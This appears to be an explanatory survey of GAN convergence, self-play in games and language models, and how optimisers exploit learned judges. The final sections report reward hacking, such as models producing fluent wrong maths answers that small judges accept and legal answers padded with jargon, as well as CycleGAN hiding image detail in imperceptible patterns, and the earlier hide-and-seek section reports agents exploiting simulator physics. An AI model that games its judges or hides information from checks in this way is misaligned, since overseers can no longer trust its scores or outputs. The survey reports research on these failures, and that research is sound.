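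In 2017, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that GAN training converges if it starts near an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They assumed, among other things, that the data are spread throughout the space of possible examples. Photographs probably aren't, since almost all combinations of pixels look like static and the realistic ones occupy a much thinner region. The Dirac-GAN shows that the proof fails without an assumption like this. It is hard to say how often real GANs fail for this reason because, as Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a reliable measure of convergence for large networks.

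### Hidden games and false equilibria

Training changes a network's parameters, but the two networks in a GAN compete through their outputs. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies a simplified version called the *hidden bilinear game*, in which a smooth function turns each player's parameters into that player's move in a simple game. In matching pennies, for example, each player could have one parameter that sets the probability of playing heads.

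Flokas and colleagues mostly analysed training with infinitely small steps, from starting points that allow the players to reach the equilibrium. In games with two choices per player, they found a quantity that stays constant throughout training, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, and the parameters follow a closed loop. In larger games, such as a hidden rock-paper-scissors, the path may not close, but for certain functions, including the S-shaped sigmoid, it almost always comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point. With sigmoid functions and steps of ordinary size, the energy-like quantity never falls, so the players cannot converge to the equilibrium unless they start there.

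Training can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium, so stopping alone doesn't show that it has reached one. If a player's function has a local peak, its gradient there is zero and the parameters stop moving, even when a different move would win more. Flokas and colleagues constructed games where this happens from a sizeable set of starting points.

### How hard an equilibrium is to find

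A better method might still find the equilibrium. Efficient methods exist when the payoff is bowl-shaped in one player's variables and dome-shaped in the other's, but neural networks rarely produce such payoffs. For smooth games in general, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so an efficient way to decide this would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

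They then considered an easier target, an approximate local equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by moving a short distance δ. In the (*x* − *y*)² game, the point *x* = *y* = ½ qualifies if δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, because the *y* player can gain only 0.01 by moving 0.1. With the same ε, it doesn't qualify if δ is 0.5, because the *y* player can gain 0.25 by moving that far.

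Such points always exist when δ is small enough compared with ε, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a solver gets the start of one trail through an enormous network and rules for moving forwards and backwards, and must find an end. The trail may be extremely long, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an end.

Training two opposed networks is much harder than ordinary minimisation because there is generally no single quantity that each step lowers. In ordinary minimisation, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss, which cannot fall below a certain value, so large reductions cannot continue indefinitely. Gradient descent can therefore find a point where a smooth loss is flat to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² gradient calculations, however many parameters the model has.

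The 2020 proof did not quite apply to GANs, because it used games where one player's choice restricts the other's, and a generator's parameters do not restrict the discriminator's. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the others.

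A few months later, in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. It applies to every method that gets information about the game only by querying payoffs and gradients at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables or with 1/ε, even with unlimited computation between queries.

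Simple payoffs can be hard to solve too. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms. The payoff *xy* is also quadratic, but it is easy to solve because neither player has variables that multiply each other.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every game, but the hard games in the proofs encode difficult puzzles that a typical GAN may not contain. The results are a good reason to doubt that any one technique will stabilise training in every case, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular GAN can settle.

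### Mode collapse and overpowering discriminators

Mode collapse has at least two possible explanations. One is that the generator keeps changing its output in response to the discriminator. In the two-outcome example from the previous section, a generator fully optimised against a fixed discriminator switched to producing only B. The best discriminator then gives A the higher output, so the generator's best response is to produce only A. Once the discriminator adapts, the best response is to produce only B again.

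Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, suggest instead that training has settled at a poor local equilibrium. They observed that at such points the discriminator's score often changes very sharply around some real examples. When they penalised sharp changes, fewer runs collapsed. This fits their explanation but does not rule out the other, since a smoother score could also reduce how much the generator shifts in response to the discriminator. Tracking whether missing kinds of example come and go during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

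A discriminator can also overpower the generator, as the Dirac-GAN shows. If the generator's output stays at θ = 1, a steeper slope ψ always raises the discriminator's payoff, so there is no best slope. The generator's gradient is ψ/(1 + e^ψ), which is about 0.27 at a slope of 1 but only 0.0005 at a slope of 10. The discriminator with the higher payoff therefore gives the generator a signal about 600 times weaker.

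The non-saturating loss avoids this problem, but its gradient can be large enough to carry the generator well past the data in one step. The gradient is ψ/(1 + e^(−ψ)), which is about 10 when the slope ψ is 10, or about 14 times its value at a slope of 1.

### What the remedies guarantee

*Gradient penalties* penalise a discriminator for being steep. Mescheder and colleagues subtract (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective in the Dirac-GAN, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. When θ = 1 and γ = 1, the discriminator's best slope is about 0.4, and it falls to zero as the generator approaches the data. The penalty damps the motion of the two networks, as friction damps a pendulum. Near the equilibrium, any positive γ turns the circle into an inward spiral if the learning rate is small enough, and at γ = 1 the parameters approach the equilibrium without circling.

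For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, on either real or generated examples (R3GAN uses both penalties). They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from them. It therefore does not cover the games where Farnia and Ozdaglar found no equilibrium, nor does it show that training will get near an equilibrium.

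The usual Wasserstein penalty, which pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, does not make the Dirac-GAN converge with a fixed number of critic updates, and neither does Kodali and colleagues' penalty. Both have worked well on real images, so a method that fails on the Dirac-GAN can still be useful. In Mescheder and colleagues' tests on ImageNet and on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images of faces, unpenalised training quickly collapsed, while training with the penalty on real images was stable.

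Extragradient and optimistic updates have their firmest guarantees in simple games. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that optimistic updates get close to equilibrium in games like *xy* with any number of variables, and that the remaining error shrinks with the step size. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves convergence for a wider class, called coherent problems. Both results are for exact gradients, but GANs estimate gradients from small batches of examples. According to *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020), this noise can stop the ordinary extragradient method from converging even in games like *xy*. The paper's remedy is to make the trial step larger than the real one. In practice the gains have been modest. Gidel and colleagues improved two measures of picture quality on CIFAR-10 by 4–6%.

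*Different learning speeds* let the discriminator stay near its best reply while the generator changes slowly. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves that this leads to a local equilibrium if the discriminator would settle at a best reply to any fixed generator, and the generator would settle against that reply. The Dirac-GAN doesn't meet the first condition, because its discriminator has no best slope unless θ is exactly 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that different speeds did not help in that case.

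Modelling the adversary as an algorithm changes the problem by replacing the ideal discriminator with one that takes a limited number of steps. In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) restart the discriminator before every generator update, let it take those steps, and then train the generator to account for the discriminator's full response.

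The game *xy* shows why this works. Suppose the *y* player always starts from 0 and takes ten steps of size 0.1 while *x* stays fixed. Each step adds 0.1*x*, so *y* ends up equal to *x* and the payoff is *x*². The *x* player can now minimise *x*² by gradient descent, and a step size of 0.1 multiplies *x* by 0.8 each time. If the *x* player ignores how its choice affects *y*'s reply, each step multiplies *x* by 0.9 instead, so *x* still shrinks, but more slowly. Fiez and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Dirac-GAN, where both versions converged but the one that accounted for the reply was faster.

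Fiez and colleagues' method provably reaches an approximate resting point in on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient calculations, and it cannot cycle. The proof requires a smooth, bounded payoff and an adversary whose reply changes smoothly with the generator. This is consistent with the hardness results because the resting point is only for a game against this limited adversary, and a stronger discriminator might still find flaws. In a test with data in eight clusters, where standard GAN training can fail, the generator recovered all eight in each of ten runs. The networks were tiny, and the researchers left large GANs to future work.

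### Cycling without improving

Training can go on forever without making either network more capable. In the hidden game of matching pennies, both players' parameters return to their starting values after each cycle, so the players have the same abilities after a million cycles as after one. The two-outcome GAN can alternate forever between producing only A and producing only B. Each switch beats the current discriminator, but the generator never gets closer to producing half of each.

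Larger numbers also do not always mean that a player has improved. In the game *xy*, suppose that a new opponent can choose only values between −1 and 1. A player at *x* can lose at most the size of *x* to this opponent, so a player who has spiralled out from 1 to 145 can lose 145 times as much as before.

Networks can also improve without settling. The GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested had learnt to produce digits and faces, although none had reached an equilibrium. To tell whether a network is improving, engineers have to test it against something fixed, such as a set of photographs or a stored copy of an earlier opponent.

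## How far does competition push the abilities of both sides?

Self-play has produced very large gains, measured against fixed opponents. A program that starts with only the rules of chess can become stronger than any human within hours. Its opponent improves along with it, so the games stay close and nobody has to design exercises of increasing difficulty.

### AlphaZero

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. Its single neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.

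1. Search. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. The network scores the position at the end of each continuation, and the program adds that score to the running average of every move that led there.
2. Play. The program picks a move according to how often the search explored each one, then does the same for the other side until the game ends. It stores every position, the search's preferences and the final result.
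3. Retrain. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

The loop works because the search plays better than the network alone. If the network assigns a move a probability of 10%, but 60% of the continuations the search explores begin with that move, retraining raises the network's probability for it, and the next search starts from a better network.

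DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for 700,000 updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. After about four hours it passed Stockfish, then the leading chess program. In a 100-game match between them, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Critics said the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games under tournament time limits, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts suspect, extra skill should bring fewer and fewer wins as both sides approach perfect play.

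### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tried self-play in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps, and could push objects or lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. The hiders scored 1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither side was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

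| Stage | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
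| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end at stage 4. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them propel themselves even when their feet were off the ground. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said it had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies. Packt Hub reported that hiders also pushed ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. A few hiders grabbed a box and kept running away with it until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the arena.

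These exploits are a small example of open-ended means, because the contest rewarded anything that worked in the simulator, including moves its makers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. But Baker and colleagues called the simulator's space of strategies "inherently bounded" and thought it unlikely to yield more than six stages. Getting that far also took a lot of computation. Their standard set-up reached stage 4 in 34 hours, while runs with batches a quarter of the size or smaller never converged.

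The skills were also fairly specific to the game. Agents that had trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of five separate tests of memory and construction, and no better on the other two.

### Strength and cycling

Competition can stop improving both sides once they play the game perfectly. Noughts and crosses, for example, has only 5,478 legal positions, and two perfect players always draw. In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can instead cycle through the same strategies forever without progress.

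Most games are partly a test of strength and partly a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues studied a kind of two-player zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same agents, and proved that any game of this kind splits into two parts. In the *transitive* part, each agent has a strength and the stronger one wins. In the *cyclic* part, every agent breaks even on average.

Suppose that program A beats B by an average of 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. A program's strength is its average margin against all three, counting a tie with itself. A's is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. If strength alone determined the margins, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1 and A would beat C by 2. The actual margins differ from these by 3 points each, in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the same cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

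A learner that trains only against the latest opponent can move from program C to B to A and back to C, beating the previous program each time. The last step makes it weaker overall, even though C beats A. Training against a pool of past opponents helps because, when the learner faces A, B and C equally often, A scores best and the learner has no reason to return to C.

A pool doesn't remove the cycle, because C still beats A. The only strategy that no opponent can beat on average is to play as A 4/9 of the time, as B 1/9 of the time and as C 4/9 of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed growing a varied population of agents and using its equilibrium mixture instead of a single best player.

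DeepMind used a more elaborate pool, called a league, for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main agents trained against themselves and past versions from across the league, playing more games against those they found hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses and did not need to play well in general. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But a league can only correct weaknesses that some member finds. Even very strong Go programs trained by self-play have lost to opponents built to exploit them.

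### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, researchers have tried to repeat these successes with language models. Developers also use self-play in safety training, but the work described here aims to improve reasoning. A board game has rules that determine who wins, while a language model needs a supply of problems and some way to check the answers. Four systems show the main ways of providing both: *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

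| System | Who sets the task | Who solves it | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model, which writes short Python programs | The same model | Python, which runs the program |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model, called the Challenger, which writes maths questions | A second copy, the Solver | A majority vote among the Solver's own answers |
| SPIRAL | The model, as the opponent in simple games | The same model, on the other side | The rules of the game |
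| Self-Guided Self-Play | A copy of the model, called the Conjecturer, which writes theorems | A second copy, the Solver | Lean, a program that checks proofs |

In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Suppose it writes a program that doubles every number in a list. It can then set three kinds of task: predict the output for [1, 4], find an input that gives [2, 8], or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The model's reward for setting a task is one minus its success rate at solving it, so a task it solves a quarter of the time gives a reward of 0.75. The reward is zero if it always or never solves the task, so the highest rewards go to the hardest tasks it can sometimes solve.

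Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on coding and maths tests that the models had not trained on. The average rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 40.2 to 50.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

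In R-Zero, nothing outside the model checks the answers. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger, which writes the questions, gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match the most common one. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match. Each round trains the Solver for 15 steps. The next table gives average maths scores for three model sizes.

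| Parameters | Before training | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and every model later lost some of it. Part of the gain had little to do with competition. When an untrained Challenger set the questions, the largest of these models still gained about 2.4 of its 6.5 points, and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 of its 5.1.

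Errors in the majority vote are a likely cause of the decline. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were right, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79% to 63%. But Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. In a second check with a different judge, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the figure was 49%. They suggest that training only on self-made data may also narrow the range of a model's output.

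In SPIRAL, a model played noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game against itself. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5. The same model scored 39.7 when it was instead trained to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model. A model that already had extensive training in reasoning gained only 1.4 points from self-play, rising from 60.4 to 61.8. This suggests that the games mostly taught general habits, such as working through cases one by one, which this model largely had already.

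Liu and colleagues' model kept winning 50–52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign of a steady challenge. The figure would be much the same if both versions had stopped improving. Their comparison with fixed opponents is better evidence. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off below those of the self-play model. The self-play model's results on the games themselves were less impressive, as it won 59.5% of its matches against another version of Gemini across six games, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

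### Where the later systems levelled off

Systems from 2026 extend the method to new kinds of task, and most show the same early rise followed by a plateau. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions that require searching for information and another answers them, while a search engine keeps both tied to real facts. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher with access to extra information. After one round, its student matched or beat *Dr. Zero*'s final results, but after the second round the gains were small and one model got slightly worse. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to use software tools. Over five rounds, its smaller models peaked around the third, while a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end.

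*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) also found that gains stopped after the third of six rounds. A ceiling was to be expected in this case, because the method trains a model to imitate a given set of example answers.

Some of these plateaus involve cycling. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), question-setting models can vary their questions within a round but return to the same types in later rounds. They can also reword a question so that it looks new but calls for the same reasoning. The solver then gets a seemingly endless supply of problems without having to learn anything more. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in long conversations between copies of a model, which drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic.

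### Testing the checker

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how much the checker matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a version of the Absolute Zero task in which the model predicts what a program will print. A filter admitted a program to the training set only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With this filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71%, even when the solver's reward came from agreement among its own answers, with no reference to the true output. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

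The collapse happened in two ways. Models rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong, which earned the full reward and left nothing to improve. When models were rewarded for true outputs, the training set filled with programs whose output changed between runs, so there was often no right answer to learn. To confirm this, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, models rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%.

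When the filter let through 20% of the programs that should have failed, final accuracy suffered little and was still 65%. When it let through 40% of them, accuracy was below 1%.

Even with the strict filter, the model stopped improving at about step 440. Accuracy had risen quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver reused stored problems. By the time it levelled off, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs were suitable for training. Pu and colleagues conclude that the proposer had run out of new problems at the right level of difficulty, and they suggest adding some from outside.

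### A longer run with a proof checker

Bailey and colleagues set out to make self-play last longer. They argue that nothing limits it in principle, but that the Conjecturer in earlier systems eventually learns to earn its reward with useless problems. Lean checks whether a proof is correct and does not measure whether the theorem was worth proving.

One system had 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem the Solver had not yet proved, the Conjecturer wrote an easier, related one for it to practise on. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward was this score multiplied by a measure of difficulty, so a hard but irrelevant theorem earned little.

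When the researchers removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals. The Solver could prove many of them, but they helped it less with the theorems that mattered. Freezing the Conjecturer avoided this problem, but the Solver soon mastered everything that the frozen copy tended to write.

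The full system did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Bailey and colleagues estimated from the curves that it would eventually prove a 7% higher share of them. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The Guide's contribution was modest. It raised the estimated final share from 65.5% to 67.1%, and these estimates could vary by about 1.1%.

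After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had up to eight attempts per theorem in every round, or about 1,600 in total, and trained on its successes between rounds. The result still shows that long self-play can improve a small model substantially.

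### What set the ceilings

None of these experiments shows ability rising without limit, and no finite run could. A run can only show that scores were still rising when it ended, as with the larger Absolute Zero models and the largest *Tool-R0* model. Those runs ended because of the developers' budget, so nobody knows where the scores would have levelled off. Test scores also can't exceed 100%, and the curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to their results assumes that progress eventually flattens.

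The game itself is a good explanation for the ceiling in noughts and crosses and probably in hide-and-seek, but not for most of the language models, which always had more Python programs to write or theorems to prove. Even in SPIRAL, where the games were very simple, the trained model had room to improve. It won 33% of its trading games against Gemini, while the ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46%.

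The evidence for the checker is stronger, because Pu and colleagues changed only the filter. But a reliable checker prevented collapse without preventing a plateau, both in their experiment and in theorem proving without a Guide. Once the answers are trustworthy, the limit seems to be a shortage of useful new problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) similarly argues that once a model has learned what it can from its own data, further training amounts to copying itself. Outside data can help at that point. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems after R-Zero, and it scored 2.35 points higher than when trained on those problems alone.

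Self-play is harder to extend to essays or advice, because no program can mark them. For these tasks, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the question-setter and the solver. The judge's errors then become another possible source of collapse.

Larger models improved for longer in R-Zero, Absolute Zero and *Tool-R0*, but size was not the only factor. With the Absolute Zero method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.2 points, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained heavily on code gained 5.7. Self-play may depend on skills the model already has, because the solver must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it. The models trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. If the trend with size continues, larger models could keep improving for much longer.

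## What happens when one side learns to exploit the other's errors?

A judge that learned from examples gives some answers higher scores than they deserve. An optimiser rewarded by that judge gains as much from an overrated answer as from a good one with the same score, so a longer search tends to find more overrated answers. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

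### Why more search finds more errors

Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question and a judge picks the one with the highest score. The true quality of the answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. One answer in 1,000 has a true quality of 0 but contains a trick that earns it a score of 10.

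| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The ordinary errors do little harm. Without the trick, half of the winner's score would be luck, but the winner's true quality would keep rising with the number of answers. The rare, large error makes true quality fall, and this can't be seen from the scores because they rise all the way down the table.

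If someone marks the trick answers as average and retrains the judge, the trick stops working, and more search improves the answers again until it finds another trick. A GAN makes this kind of correction in every round, but a frozen judge is never corrected. When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze their discriminators, their pictures soon got worse.

Retraining one side does not always stop the other from exploiting its errors. In ROAD, the discriminator kept training, but the generator still adapted to the single random mixing of features that the discriminator used. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computer screens, describes an agent called WebRL whose judge trains on the agent's own recent attempts. This leaves the agent fewer cases to exploit that are unfamiliar to the judge, but the survey still calls robustness under sustained optimisation an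 open problem.

### CycleGAN's hidden patterns

CycleGAN is a 2017 system that converts images from one style to another and back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator turned photographs into maps, and the other turned maps into photographs. Two discriminators checked whether the results looked like real maps and photographs. A further loss penalised any difference between a photograph and its reconstruction after conversion to a map and back.

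The second generator reconstructed the photographs almost perfectly, which should have been impossible. A map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many different photographs match the same map. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the generator restored the dots exactly.

The first generator had encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern of tiny variations in brightness. Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by increasing the local contrast, then tested its effect.

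- They added random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. This changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect. The second generator was therefore relying mostly on the fine pattern and much less on the visible map.
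- They pasted a tree into a photograph of a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees.

Slightly altering an unrelated map could make the second generator produce almost any chosen photograph. The alteration needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the second generator was becoming more sensitive to hidden patterns. The two generators shared the reconstruction loss, so both benefited from the hidden code, and the discriminators were too weak to prevent it.

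Nothing in the experiment suggests that either network represented what it was doing as cheating. Minimising the loss required information that a map cannot carry openly, and training produced generators that hid it in the map. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for this information, which would make hiding it less necessary.

### How far a judge can be trusted

For language models, the learned judge is usually a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with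 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

The experiments used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one the small judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising well past the gold score's peak.

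To compare runs, they measured the distance *d* between the optimised model and the original, defined as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The gold score *R* followed these curves, where α and β depend on the judge:

Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

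Larger judges had a smaller β, so exploiting them took more optimisation. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the judge more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. Penalising drift from the original model worked much like stopping early.

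Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Ordinary random errors cannot explain the fall, for the same reason as in the first table.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the effect of retraining. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new judge at each stage, the final score rises by β*d* log *k*. The peak is then *k* times as far away and *k* times as high. The calculation assumes that each new judge is as reliable as the first and that the distances add up, and they expected it to fail once the stages became too short.

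A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain from optimisation. In their simplified model, the best possible improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed during optimisation. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimisation cannot help without more data. More data helps slowly, since increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

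The test used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and small judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels had no noise, the predicted curve explained 97–99% of the variation in peak scores. For the smallest judge, a plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact square root.

### Newer judges and the same errors

Many developers now use a language model to judge whether an answer is correct or good. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school maths problems, rewarding answers that a frozen judge marked correct. The judge received the problem and the worked answer but not the true solution. The table shows results on 200 new problems after 150 training steps.

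| Judge | Model in training | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
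| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |

The wrong answers were fluent. In one problem, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The largest Qwen judge accepted the answer.

When Wang rewarded actually correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the judge was at least part of the reason that model had not improved. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct rewards. Within each family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76% and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%.

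Neither these runs nor the early checkpoints of a legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) showed the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. Between steps 15 and 45, the legal model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

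A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like Gao and colleagues' with the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Judges that gave a score immediately all led to severe reward hacking, and larger ones only delayed it. Judges trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning seemed to solve the problem, because models trained with them earned high scores from the gold judge too.

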